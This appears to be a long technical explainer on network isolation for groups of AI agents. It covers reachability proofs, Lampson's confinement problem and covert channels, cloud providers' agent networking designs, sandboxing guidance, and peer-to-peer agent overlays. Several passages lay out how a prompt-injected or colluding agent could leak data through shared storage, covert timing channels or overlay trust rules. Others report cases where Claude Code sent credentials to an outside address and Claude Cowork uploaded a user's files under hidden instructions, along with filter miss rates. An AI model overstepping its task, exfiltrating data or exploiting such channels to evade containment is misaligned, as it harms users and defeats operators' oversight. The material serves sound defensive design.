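Working with sets of headers makes the check practical, because a 100-bit header has about 10³⁰ possible values, far too many to test individually. Kazemian and colleagues tried their software on Stanford University's backbone, which had more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access rules. A reachability test between the routers serving the student dormitories and the computer science department took 13 seconds and confirmed the restrictions described in the administrator's configuration comments. The software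 also found 12 paths on which packets could loop, caused by the interaction of two protocols that each worked correctly alone.

The same method can check whether two slices (portions of a network reserved for different users) stay separate. The software first looks for headers that belong to both slices on the same port. It then applies every rule that rewrites headers, because changing a packet's address can move it from one slice to another. Checking a new slice for overlap with 500 existing ones took under five seconds if each slice needed 50 patterns to describe it, but about half an hour if each needed 1,000.

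These checks work on a snapshot of the network, so they can miss a bad rule that appears and disappears between snapshots. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) checks each rule after an SDN controller sends it but before it takes effect on the switches. Most changes affect few packets, so VeriFlow checks only those. It sorts them into classes, where every device treats all the packets in a class alike. If a network has a rule for 10.0.2.0/24 and the controller adds one for 10.0.0.0/16, there are three classes to check within the /16: the addresses below the /24 block, those in it and those above it. VeriFlow draws a forwarding graph for each class and looks for violations of the operator's requirements, such as a path between two segments that should have none. If it finds a violation, it can reject the rule or let it through and raise an alarm.

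In a simulated network of 172 routers, VeriFlow's check took 0.38 milliseconds on average, and 94.5% of the updates affected only one class. Large changes take longer to check. When Khurshid and colleagues removed a link, VeriFlow needed 1.15 seconds on average. It may then have to let new rules through before checking them, which weakens the guarantee during large changes.

Checking between the controller and the switches also helps a firm whose coding agent can edit the network policy. The operator doesn't have to trust the controller's software, or whoever wrote its latest rules, as long as the requirements are stored where the agent cannot change them.

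### Amazon's reachability proofs

Amazon applies similar reasoning to its customers' virtual networks. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool named Tiros, which combines a general specification of how Amazon's route tables, firewalls and other components behave with a snapshot of a particular network's machines, subnets and settings. One version of the specification has more than 240 logical rules. Tiros turns the specification, the snapshot and a question such as "which machines can the internet reach on port 22?" into a logical formula, and an automated solver works out the answer without sending any packets.

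One rule in the specification defines when a person logged in to one machine can get to another, directly or through a chain of intermediate machines. It is recursive in the same way as the reachability rules above, except that the intermediate machines relay logins instead of text.

The faster of two solvers took a median of 1.39 seconds and at most 2.6 seconds on 10,000 customer snapshots. Solving time depended on more than size. On one artificial network of 10,000 machines with a vast number of separate paths, the same solver took almost an hour, while the usually slower one took 81 seconds.

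In *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, a later Amazon paper, Bayless, Backes and colleagues say that Tiros will find a path if one exists, for the subset of Amazon's network features it supports. If there is no path, their extension shows a possible route and the settings that block it. They designed this to help customers repair broken connections, but it is also useful for judging isolation. If only one setting blocks the route from the web reader to the records agent, a single mistaken edit would open it.

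According to AWS's documentation, *How Reachability Analyzer works*, the product built on Tiros analyzes only IPv4, the older of the two internet address formats, so machines it reports as "not reachable" may still be able to connect over IPv6. It also does not support firewall rules that list permitted sites by domain name, which is a natural way to write an allowlist for a web-browsing agent. Amazon staff wrote the later paper alone and the earlier one with two outside co-authors. Outsiders have little means of checking the model against the closed system it describes.

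### What the proofs leave out

A proof of this kind shows that no packet can travel from one given place to another under the rules in the configuration snapshot, if the devices behave as the model assumes. It doesn't cover faulty switch software or changes made after the snapshot.

It also leaves out what permitted services do. Kazemian and colleagues exclude the data in a packet from their model because it normally has no effect on forwarding. That makes sense for a router, but the data contains the messages agents send each other. A solver can prove that the coder and the mail agent share only a name server, but not that they cannot exchange text through it. Nor can it prove that the program listening on the coder's one open port has no flaw that would let a caller take over the machine.

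*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports experiments in which a tool carries out a protected action only after checking a proof of authorisation. If every such action has to pass the check, the design guarantees that invalid proofs fail. But a compromised agent with a genuine signing key can still make a false claim that satisfies the policy. The paper concludes that the pattern of connections alone cannot show whether a group of agents is safe. It recommends that tests record separately which messages arrive, which authorisations pass, what agents propose and what tools do. Its tasks are synthetic, so they do not show how common such failures are in real systems.

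### Lampson's confinement problem

The difficulty is much older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants it to do its work without passing any of the data to the program's owner. Lampson notes that a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly produces wrong results that the customer can point to.

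Lampson groups the ways information can get out into three kinds. A *storage channel* is any storage that the confined program can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. The firm's repository is one, and so was the shared service through which agents communicated in the July 2026 incident. A *legitimate channel* is an output that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to see and which could carry a little extra information. Every answer the agents give the planner is also a legitimate channel. A *covert channel* is one that was never meant to carry information, such as a program's effect on the speed of a computer it shares with another program.

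The simplest remedy is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson considers this quite impractical, and an agent could hardly work that way because it has to call a language model to choose its next action. He proposes a weaker rule that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. In the graph, this means following the arrows out of the web reader and checking that each point along the way is trusted or confined. Lampson also requires that a confined program keep no memory between calls, but many agents keep such memory to be more useful.

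For legitimate and covert channels, he proposes masking, which lets the caller determine everything the program puts into them. The planner could fix the length, format and arrival time of the coder's answers, for example. The system underneath then has to enforce these limits, even if that means slowing the program down.

Lampson argues that confinement is possible in principle, but his argument assumes that his list of examples is complete. He doubts that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. One of his examples needs no more than permission to read files, so the counts for read-only access to the repository hold only if reading has no effect that another agent can observe. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends his question from programs with a known specification to agents that learn and act strategically. This problem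 is harder because nobody can inspect a specification to find out which channels such an agent might use.

### The cost of closing every channel

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. A supplier therefore usually can't patch them as bugs. According to lecture slides from Portland State University (2007), they arise from shared resources, and more efficient sharing increases the risk. Clouds are cheap largely because customers share hardware, so ending that sharing also removes much of the saving.

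The alternative is to hide the effects of sharing, which slows the system. Suppose a shared database usually answers in 20 milliseconds but takes 2 seconds when it is busy. To keep one agent from using the delay to learn anything about another's activity, the firm would have to make every answer take 2 seconds, a hundred times as long as usual. In a 1975 reply to Lampson, quoted in slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner found that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Designers still often leave the problem unaddressed. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for code that agents run, explicitly excludes side channels (unintended leaks through effects such as timing) and flaws in the operating system's kernel.

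Lampson's less demanding suggestion is to accept some leakage and limit its rate. However, even a channel that carries only 1 bit a second can leak 86,400 bits (10.8 kilobytes) a day, which is enough for several pages of plain text.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the firm is protecting. At that rate, a one-gigabyte customer database would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit secret key would take just over four minutes. Limiting the rate therefore protects large collections of data much better than it protects passwords and keys. The firm can protect those by keeping them off the agents' machines or by using keys that expire within a minute.

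A covert channel also needs a receiver that can interpret it. If the other agents are behaving normally, the channel is of little use to a web reader that has read a malicious page, so the firm should deal with the repository and the planner's free-text messages first. If agents are cooperating without permission, limiting the channel's rate is still worthwhile, but the firm cannot assume that they are unable to communicate.

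## Virtual private clouds for agents: what providers' designs specify

A cloud provider runs many customers' virtual machines on the same servers and cables, and keeps their traffic apart mainly by encapsulation, which overlay networks also use. Encapsulation wraps each packet in an added header containing a number that identifies its virtual network. The length of that number in bits limits how many virtual networks the provider can keep separate.

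### One address, two customers

Older networks separate groups of machines with VLANs (virtual local area networks), which label traffic with a 12-bit number. The standard reserves two of the 4,096 possible values, and a large cloud would soon use up the remaining 4,094. VXLAN (Virtual Extensible LAN), a common encapsulation format, has a 24-bit identifier, which allows about 16.8 million segments. Some providers use their own formats, which work on the same principle.

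The provider also needs a table that gives the physical server behind each virtual address. Suppose that the five-agent firm has identifier 70001 and that another customer, with identifier 70002, happens to use the same addresses:

| Virtual network | Virtual address | Physical server |
|---|---|---|
| 70001 | 10.0.2.20 (the firm's coder) | 172.20.3.9 |
| 70002 | 10.0.2.20 (a stranger's machine) | 172.20.8.4 |

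When the firm's planner sends a packet to 10.0.2.20, the server's software looks up the identifier and the address together, so it can find only the coder. The planner cannot choose a different identifier, because the software adds it after the packet leaves the virtual machine. Even an agent with full administrator rights on its machine is therefore confined to its own virtual network.

VXLAN neither encrypts packets nor checks who sent them. Anyone who could send packets directly over the underlay could write any identifier into them. The isolation therefore depends on keeping customers' machines off the underlay. A program that escaped from its virtual machine into the server's own software would defeat that isolation.

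All five of the firm's agents share identifier 70001, so encapsulation does nothing to separate them from one another.

### What the customer controls

The components below are Amazon's, and other clouds have close equivalents. The last column gives a default or limit that matters when the machines run agents.

| Component | What it does | Point to check |
|---|---|---|
| Subnet | Groups machines in one block of addresses | Traffic inside a subnet never passes the subnet's access list |
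| Route table | Gives the next stop for traffic leaving a subnet | It starts with a route to the whole VPC |
| Security group | Permits connections to and from a machine's network interface | A new group permits all outgoing traffic |
| Network access list | Permits or denies packets entering or leaving a subnet | The default list permits everything |
| Private endpoint | Makes an outside service reachable without the internet | It may open the whole service unless a policy narrows it |
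| Peering | Links two VPCs directly | A third VPC cannot send packets through the link |
| Transit gateway | Links many VPCs through one hub | With default settings, all attached VPCs can reach one another |

Security groups do most of the traffic filtering between agents. A rule can name another group instead of an address, for example "accept port 8443 from the planner's group", so it stays correct when the planner's address changes. Security groups can only permit traffic, so the firm needs a network access list to deny traffic explicitly.

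Peering is not transitive, which makes it look safer than a transit gateway. If the web reader's VPC is peered with the planner's, and the planner's with the records agent's, packets from the web reader cannot pass through the planner's VPC to the records agent. But the planner can still relay text between the two agents.

### Two packets through the firm's VPC

Suppose the firm gives each agent its own virtual machine, security group and subnet within 10.0.0.0/16. The planner's group permits outgoing connections to port 8443 on the four workers. Each worker's group accepts connections on port 8443 only from the planner's group, and the firm has deleted the default rule that permits all outgoing traffic. The web reader may also connect to a proxy that provides access to the web.

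When the planner has a job for the coder, the packet passes through these steps:

1. The planner's machine sends a packet from 10.0.1.10 to port 8443 at 10.0.2.20. Software on the physical server checks the planner's outgoing rules and finds one that permits it.
2. The route table marks 10.0.0.0/16 as local, so the packet stays inside the VPC. The subnet's access list, still at its default, lets it out.
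3. The software looks up 10.0.2.20 in network 70001, wraps the packet and addresses the outer packet to the server at 172.20.3.9.
4. That server unwraps the packet, checks the access list of the coder's subnet and the coder's incoming rules, and delivers it.

Security groups track open connections, so the coder's reply needs no rule of its own. Access lists don't track connections, so a firm that tightens them must allow replies separately.

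Suppose the web reader has opened a malicious page and tries to connect to the records agent at 10.0.4.40. The local route covers that address and the mapping table has an entry for it, so neither stops the packet. But the web reader's outgoing rules permit only connections to the proxy and answers to the planner, so its server drops the packet before wrapping it. If the default outgoing rule had been left in place, the packet would have crossed the underlay and the records agent's server would have dropped it, so the path opens only if the rules at both ends are wrong. The web reader gets no error message and waits until the connection times out, but the firm can see the refusal if it has turned on flow logs, the VPC's record of connections.

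### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Firms increasingly let the provider run their agents. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, for example, hosts agents in Amazon's own account, outside the customer's VPC. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, the service can create network interfaces in subnets that the customer chooses. Agents can open connections into the VPC through these interfaces, but nothing in the VPC can use them to open a connection to an agent. The customer's security groups limit what the agents can reach. To give an agent access to a database, the customer would set the agent's security group to allow outgoing traffic to the database's group on port 3306, and the database's group to accept that traffic from the agent's group.

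Agents with the same subnet and security group settings share these interfaces. If the firm gives all five agents the same settings, the rule that lets the records agent reach the database also lets the web reader reach it. The firm can avoid this by giving each agent its own security group.

An agent connected to a VPC can reach only that VPC at first. It gets internet access if the customer adds a NAT gateway, a device that lets private machines open outside connections. But the VPC connection changes only the outgoing side. AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* sets out four arrangements, each stricter than the one before:

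| Arrangement | How callers reach the agent | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Public address, with authentication | The internet |
| With a VPC connection | Public address, with authentication | The VPC, plus the internet if the VPC has a route |
| With a policy on callers | Only from a named VPC or address range | As above |
| Isolated VPC | Only from the named VPC | The VPC and a few Amazon services |

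AWS explicitly warns that connecting an agent to a VPC does not close the agent's public address.

AWS describes the isolated VPC as "complete isolation". The VPC is isolated from the internet, but its agents still need private endpoints for the registry that holds their program images, the S3 storage service and the logging service. If two agents can write to the same S3 storage, they can leave each other messages without an internet connection. AWS recommends giving the S3 endpoint a policy that permits only reads from the storage that holds the image files. An endpoint policy applies to individual requests, so it can enforce read-only access, which a packet filter cannot do.

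Agents on AgentCore can also message each other using the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard format for requests between agents. AWS's *A2A protocol contract* requires each agent to publish an agent card, a short description of its skills and address. In the sample card, the address belongs to Amazon's service, which authenticates the caller and passes the message on. The planner's calls to the coder and the mail agent therefore go to the same destination, so a security group on the planner's side can allow or block the whole service but not individual agents behind it.

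### Policies on who may call

AWS's *Resource-based policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes two kinds of access policy. One is attached to a caller and lists what the caller may do, while the other is attached to an agent and lists who may call it, optionally only from a particular VPC. AWS refuses any call that no policy permits, and an explicit denial overrides any permission.

The document is less clear about whether other callers can invoke an agent whose policy permits the planner and does not mention anyone else. In its general table, a caller with its own permission is still allowed if the agent's policy neither allows nor denies the call. But its rules for invoking agents require the agent's policy, if there is one, to permit the call. A firm can avoid the ambiguity by explicitly denying everyone except the planner, and AWS recommends explicit denials for critical restrictions.

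How callers log in also affects how precisely a policy can restrict them. With Amazon's signed requests, a policy can name the planner's role. With OAuth, a system of access tokens, the policy has to admit all authenticated callers, narrowed only by conditions such as the source VPC. If all five agents call from the same VPC with valid tokens, this policy cannot distinguish the planner from the web reader, so the token check has to do it.

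An access policy can also check both identity and network location. In an example from AWS, two customers share one agent. The policy admits the first customer by role alone but requires the second to also send its requests from its own private network, so a credential stolen from the second customer doesn't work from anywhere else.

### Trust zones

For a group of agents, AWS recommends dividing the network by risk into public, internal operational and privileged zones. In the example firm, the web reader and the mail agent would go in the public zone because both take in text from strangers. The planner and the coder would go in the internal zone, and the records agent in the privileged zone. Each zone gets its own VPC or security groups, and peering or a transit gateway carries only the traffic the work requires.

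AWS pairs the zones with checks of the caller's identity because a rule that lets the planner's zone reach the records agent also lets in the coder, which is in the same zone. Identity checks alone wouldn't be enough either, since anyone with a stolen credential could use it from any machine that could reach the agent. The pairing is needed even more in Amazon's managed service, where agents may share an interface and receive calls through a common address.

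The guidance also covers configurations that depart from the design over time. AWS supplies ready-made checks for basic errors, such as a remote-login port open to the whole internet. Customers have to write their own check that each security group refers only to its own zone. The ready-made checks would therefore miss the kind of mistake that matters here, such as a new rule that lets the web reader's zone contact the records agent.

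### Google Cloud's private pattern

Google Cloud's reference design for groups of agents is organized like the example firm. A root agent takes requests from users and delegates them to subagents over A2A. All the agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. Network administrators keep the VPC, the firewall and the name service in one project. Developers build agents in other projects and have no permission to change the network, so a coding agent with a developer's permissions cannot rewrite the firewall either.

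Google's Agent Runtime, like AgentCore, hosts agents outside the customer's VPC. Agents have internet access by default, and Google Cloud advises customers to remove it with VPC Service Controls, a perimeter that restricts the use of Google's own services. Once the customer connects an agent to a VPC through a Private Service Connect interface, the agent loses direct internet access and can reach the web only through a proxy in the VPC. The developer specifies the proxy in the settings of the agent's software, and software that doesn't use those settings has no internet access.

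The design recommends denying outgoing traffic by default. Rules that permit known destinations come first, with priority numbers such as 100 to 1,000. The last rule, with priority 2,147,483,647, denies everything else. For agents on Agent Runtime, the firewall identifies the sender by its subnet, so the same rules apply to any two agents on the same subnet. A firm that wants different rules for the web reader and the records agent must put them on separate subnets.

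An attached agent may also reach networks beyond its own VPC. Google Cloud's *Set up a Private Service Connect interface for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that these connections, unlike peering, are transitive. If the VPC has a link to the firm's office network, the agent can use that link too unless a firewall rule blocks it. Google presents this as flexibility, which helps agents that need office data, but it also makes the default-deny rule more important.

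The larger gap is that agents on Agent Runtime can call one another directly over Google's infrastructure, and Google Cloud states that no VPC network is involved in those paths. The firewall therefore never handles those calls, and only identity permissions and the perimeter control them. A firm with a default-deny firewall policy could still have what amounts to a flat network if it has given every agent permission to call every other.

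### Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service

Microsoft distinguishes between hosted agents, which run the customer's own program, and prompt agents, which the customer only configures. According to its *Deep dive into Foundry Agent Service networking*, each hosted agent has its own small virtual machine and network interface in the customer's subnet. A prompt agent runs on computers that Microsoft manages and reaches the customer's network through a data proxy. Each project has one data proxy, and all tool calls go through it, including those of hosted agents.

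Prompt agents in the same project share the proxy, so a firewall in the customer's network cannot distinguish between them. Putting the web reader and the records agent in separate projects may not let the firewall distinguish them either, because all projects in an account use the same subnet, and at low traffic ten projects' proxies may share about one address. To give the two agents separate address ranges, the firm would need two Foundry accounts, because Microsoft's *Set up private networking for Foundry Agent Service* requires a dedicated subnet for each account.

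In Microsoft's *Agent Service and network access*, the basic setup can restrict who reaches the service, but only the setup with private networking isolates outbound traffic. Customers who prefer not to build a network can use one that Microsoft manages and choose either unrestricted internet access or approved destinations only. Once they restrict access to approved destinations, they cannot switch back. Microsoft does not yet offer logs of outgoing traffic from its managed network, so a firm could block its agents' unapproved connections without learning which ones they attempted.

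### The three designs compared

| | Amazon AgentCore | Google Agent Runtime | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming calls by default | Public address, authenticated callers | Google's service address, authorised callers | Foundry address, closed to the public in the private setup |
| Outgoing access by default | Internet, or only the VPC once connected | Internet, or only the VPC once connected | No outbound isolation in the basic setup, no public egress in the private one |
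| Calls between agents | Through Amazon's service | Through Google's infrastructure or the VPC | Networking guides cover tool calls only |
| What a firewall can tell apart | Agents with different security groups | Agents in different subnets | Hosted agents, but not prompt agents in one project |
| Controlled route to the web | NAT gateway | Web proxy | Firewall with approved domains |
| Name lookup | The VPC's name server | The VPC's private names, if the customer shares them | Private names linked to the virtual network |

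In both Amazon's and Google's designs, the network controls what an agent can reach in the customer's VPC, while identity policies largely control which agents may call one another. A firm moving its five agents from virtual machines to one of these services therefore cannot assume that its old security groups still separate them.

Google's proxy probably gives more control over web access than Amazon's NAT gateway. The gateway forwards any traffic the other rules allow, so AgentCore customers who want to approve individual websites have to add another control.

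Customers need to set up name lookup carefully in all three. Private name zones make a service's usual name lead to its private address, but if the customer forgets to link a zone, the name may lead to the public address. To check for this, Microsoft advises looking up each name from a machine inside the network. The agents also share a name server. In an Amazon VPC, security groups do not filter queries to Amazon's name server, so an agent with no permitted outgoing connections may still be able to send it queries. The customer needs a separate control to filter them.

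### Providers' documents as evidence

All of this comes from documents published by the companies that sell the services. The documents are a good source for default settings, because customers would quickly notice an error, but they include no attempts to break the isolation and no figures on how often customers misconfigure it.

These documents are not always reliable, even as statements of intent. When Microsoft (2026) announced private networking for its agent service, it promised that agent traffic never crosses the public internet. Yet its setup guide requires the registry that holds a hosted agent's program to remain reachable at a public address so that the platform can fetch the program. The promise may be true if it covers only the agent's own traffic, but a buyer could easily assume that it covers the fetching too. Kubernetes pods accept every connection until a network policy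 covers them, but Google Cloud writes that these policies deny all traffic by default. An engineer who relied on that statement could leave a whole cluster of agents open to all connections.

### Why NVIDIA makes egress limits mandatory

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls for coding agents as mandatory. They block an agent from connecting to arbitrary sites, writing files outside its working folder and changing its own configuration files. The guidance comes from NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses.

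The egress limit comes first because a prompt-injected agent with an open connection can send out passwords and source code. It can also let an attacker control the machine remotely, which makes further attacks much easier. Neither requires a flaw in the sandbox. The limit on writing files supports the egress limit, since an agent that can change its configuration may be able to run commands outside the sandbox, where the network rules don't apply. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* makes a similar argument for combining file and network isolation.

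The red team wants the operating system, rather than the agent's own software, to enforce these limits. The agent's software can inspect a command before running it but cannot monitor the programs that command starts. For outgoing connections, NVIDIA recommends a narrow allowlist and only trusted name servers, with a person approving anything else case by case. It also warns that frequent requests can cause approval fatigue.

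### Anthropic's case for hard limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of permission prompts. The figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. But Anthropic observed that the more prompts users saw, the less attention they paid to each one. It then added a sandbox that blocks network access by default and lets the agent work freely inside it, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. A hard limit can therefore improve supervision by leaving people fewer decisions to make.

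Automatic filters also miss things. One of Anthropic's filters stops about 83% of the actions in which Claude Code oversteps its task. If the misses were independent, at least one of ten such actions would get past the filter about 84% of the time. On an outside company's prompt injection benchmark, single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers made 100 attempts and adapted them to the model's responses, their success rate rose to 5–6%.

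Such filters have nothing suspicious to detect when a harmful instruction comes from the user, as happened in an internal exercise at Anthropic. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included sending credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of reach. The exercise used a single prompt, so the result is not a general failure rate, but Anthropic's conclusion does not depend on the exact rate.

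Anthropic's account of its own mistakes is more informative than a description of how its system should work, although Anthropic sells these products too and chose which failures to publish. Several of the mistakes were in parts Anthropic had built itself, while the standard virtual machines and containers held up, which is a reason for firms to use established network controls before writing their own.

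One of the failures involved Claude Cowork, a desktop agent whose allowlist included Anthropic's own service because the agent needs it to function. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload, as designed, because it checked only the destination, which was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that also checks whose credentials a request carries and rejects any that do not belong to the current session.

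Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. In the five-agent firm, a rule meant to let the coder download packages may also allow uploads, which would make the repository a path to other agents again.

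## Overlay networks for agent swarms: protocols and measurements

The designs described so far assume that one company or cloud provider runs the network beneath the agents. But many agents run elsewhere, such as on a developer's laptop, a home computer or a partner company's servers. Several groups have designed overlay networks to connect such agents and give each one its own address. The designers mainly want agents to reach one another, so how well an overlay isolates them depends on who may join it and what the underlying networks allow.

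### Agents without a stable address

Suppose the firm moves the coder to a developer's laptop at home and the planner to a machine in the office. The laptop changes networks when the developer travels and goes offline when the lid closes. Even at home, it has no address the planner can use, because the home router uses network address translation (NAT) to share one public address among many machines.

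The laptop's private address, such as 192.168.1.5, works only on the home network. When the laptop sends a packet out, the router replaces that address with its own public one, such as 203.0.113.7, picks a port such as 52000, and records that the port belongs to the laptop's connection. The router then forwards replies sent to port 52000 to the laptop and drops incoming packets that match no record. NAT therefore works much like a firewall that blocks incoming connections, although its purpose is to conserve public addresses.

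A2A and MCP run over web requests and assume the other side has a reachable address. Teodor-Ioan Calin, who develops an overlay called Pilot Protocol, argues in *Network-Layer Infrastructure for Autonomous Agent Communication* (2026) that this assumption fails for agents on laptops, small devices and company networks. An agent that A2A identifies by a web address also loses its identity when it moves. Calin estimates that 88% of network environments involve NAT, but gives no source for the figure. According to Gensyn's *Introducing AXL*, the announcement of a rival overlay, most multi-agent systems stay on one machine or need Kubernetes as a result. The problem is real and familiar from video calls and online games, though both developers have a product to promote.

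### Joining an overlay, step by step

*Pilot Protocol* (Calin, 2026) specifies the whole process. A central registry assigns addresses and stores public keys and trust relationships, and a beacon helps machines behind NAT find a path to each other. Each machine runs a daemon, a background program that handles the overlay's traffic. The coder on the laptop would join as follows.

1. The coder obtains a key pair. It signs messages with the private key, and others check the signatures with the public key.
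2. The registry assigns a 48-bit virtual address, made up of a 16-bit network number and a 32-bit agent number. The address stays the same when the laptop changes networks.
3. The laptop's daemon sends a packet to the beacon, which reports the public address and port it arrived from. The daemon registers these as the coder's current location.
4. The planner looks up the coder by name. The registry discloses a private agent's location only to agents that it trusts or that share a network with it.
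5. The planner sends a trust request with a written justification. If the coder accepts, the registry records the pair.
6. The two daemons agree on an encryption key and open a tunnel, directly if possible and otherwise through the beacon.
7. Either side can later revoke the trust, which ends their communication.

In step 6, the daemons use a Diffie–Hellman exchange. The planner's daemon picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, where *G* is an agreed point on a curve. The coder's daemon picks a secret number *b* and sends *bG*. Each daemon multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, so both get *abG*, and they derive their encryption key from it. An eavesdropper who sees only *aG* and *bG* cannot feasibly compute *abG*.

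The exchange alone doesn't prove who is at the other end, so an attacker in the middle could run one exchange with each side and read everything. Pilot therefore has a version in which each daemon signs its half, and the other side checks the signature against the public key in the registry. This makes the registry as sensitive as the controller of a software-defined network. According to Calin's specification, whoever takes over the registry could substitute keys, reassign addresses and misdirect traffic.

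The specification also lets a daemon fall back to unencrypted traffic if the other side doesn't answer the key exchange, although elsewhere it requires encryption on the internet. Someone who can block the key exchange packets might therefore force two agents to communicate without encryption.

The Pilot specification is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. Such drafts last at most six months, and this one expires on 8 October 2026. Pilot Protocol acknowledges in its announcement that the draft does not have the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Closer review would probably have caught a few errors. For example, the written form of an address has room for a 48-bit agent number, but the packet header allows only 32 bits. The specification also has the registry issue each agent's key pair, whereas Calin writes elsewhere that agents generate their own. A registry that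 creates a private key could keep a copy and impersonate the agent.

### How two machines behind NAT connect directly

If both routers drop unexpected packets, neither agent can contact the other first. *Hole punching* solves this by having both send at about the same time. Suppose the planner's packets have reached the beacon from 198.51.100.4, port 40001, and the coder's from 203.0.113.7, port 52000.

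1. The planner's daemon asks the beacon for a path to the coder, and the beacon sends each daemon the other's public address and port.
2. The planner's daemon sends a packet to the coder's public address. The office router records that it now expects answers from there. The home router may drop this packet, which does no harm.
3. The coder's daemon sends a packet to the planner's public address, and the home router makes a matching record.
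4. Each router now treats packets from the other side as answers, so the daemons can communicate directly.

This fails with symmetric NAT, where the router assigns a new port for every destination, so other agents can't use the port that the beacon saw. After three failed direct attempts, Pilot's daemon relays its packets through the beacon. The connection works the same way for the agents, though it may be slower.

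Each router forwards an outgoing packet and then receives what appears to be a reply, so its rules allow both. A firm that relies on NAT or on a ban on incoming connections therefore does not block this path.

### Trust between pairs, and its exceptions

In Pilot, agents start out private, and two agents must both consent to a trust relationship, whereas most networks admit a machine once and then let it reach many others. The firm could set up trust relationships between the planner and each of the four workers, but none between workers. This would open exactly the eight directed paths the work needs.

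Pilot approves trust requests without review in two cases, one of which is when both agents belong to the same private network. A firm that puts all five agents in one private network therefore makes all ten pairs, or 20 directed paths, available again. It could avoid this by creating four networks, each containing the planner and one worker and limited to two members. Port restrictions wouldn't help yet, because the specification only reserves a field for them.

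Pilot also approves trust automatically if both agents request it. If the web reader and the records agent each ask to trust the other, no operator has to agree. The four small networks don't prevent this because every agent also belongs to a global backbone network by default. Like the earlier designs that leave permission to the receiver, Pilot restrains unfamiliar agents but not cooperating ones. Calin also concedes that an agent manipulated by prompt injection may approve a relationship it should refuse.

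Each request includes a written justification, so if a language model reads these to decide which requests to approve, an untrusted stranger can send it text. Pilot sends the remaining requests to a human operator, which avoids that problem as long as the operator doesn't hand the job to an agent.

Pairwise trust also scales badly for group work. A hundred agents that all need to communicate require 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 relationships, so an operator will be tempted to use a shared network and its automatic approvals. Pilot also offers a broker, which forwards the messages agents publish on a topic to the agents that subscribe to it. With a separate broker, a hundred agents need only a hundred relationships, but the broker is a shared service that forwards text by design, and a subscriber can request every topic.

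### Addresses that agents create themselves

Fetch.ai's Agent Communication Network (ACN) has no central registry. In the design described in *Peer-to-peer Autonomous Agent Communication Network* (Rahmani, Minarsch and Ward, 2021), an agent's address is a hash of its public key, a short fixed-length code calculated from the key. Each agent connects through a contact peer, a program that sends and receives messages for it. When a planner agent messages a coder agent, the planner's contact peer must find out which peer serves the coder.

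The peers keep that information in a distributed hash table, a directory divided among them. A system called S/Kademlia places agents' addresses and peers in the same space of numbers and measures the distance between two numbers with the XOR operation, which gives a 1 wherever their bits differ. With four-bit numbers, the distances from the coder's entry at 1011 would be:

| Peer | XOR with 1011 | Distance |
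|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 0010 | 2 |
| 1100 | 0111 | 7 |
| 0010 | 1001 | 9 |

Peer 1001 is the nearest, so it stores the entry. The real system uses 160 bits and keeps copies on several nearby peers. A peer looking for the entry asks the closest peers it knows, which refer it to closer ones. In theory, doubling the network adds about one step to the search. The entry includes the coder's signature over its contact peer's identity, so another peer cannot falsely claim to represent the coder.

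The type of connection determines what a contact peer can read. An agent that runs its own peer behind NAT needs another peer as a relay, and the relay learns who communicates with whom and how often. A small device can delegate all peer functions to a remote peer, but that peer can read the messages unless the agents add their own encryption. If the firm's records agent delegated to a stranger's peer without this encryption, it would disclose customer data to that peer.

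AXL also derives addresses from keys. Gensyn built it on Yggdrasil, an existing overlay in which machines arrange themselves into a tree and forward one another's traffic. An application passes a message and the recipient's identifier to AXL on its own machine, and AXL delivers the message. AXL needs no administrator rights, public address or changes to the router. In Gensyn's demonstration, agents on separate machines run training experiments and share the results, and an agent can test another agent's program locally and then adopt it. This is useful for research, but it also allows a stranger's text to become running code, which the five-agent firm wanted to prevent.

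Nobody can take over an address derived from a key without the private key, and agents don't have to trust a registry operator. But nobody can withdraw such an address either, and a blocked agent can generate a new key and return under a new address. This makes a list of banned agents nearly useless, though a list of permitted agents still works. ACN has no explicit way to remove an agent, and its entries disappear only when they expire. Peers can refuse to serve outsiders, but Rahmani and colleagues intend every agent in the network to be able to find every other. Groups are separate only if they start separate networks, which both ACN and AXL allow.

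### Shared directories and agent routers

*Architecture for Agentic Overlay Networks* (Xu, Li and Zhu, 2026) describes an arrangement for many organisations that don't trust a single operator. It is also an individual Internet-Draft, written by staff at CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. It uses "overlay" more loosely than is usual in networking, because its design adds directories and common rules above ordinary internet connections but defines no new packets or tunnels.

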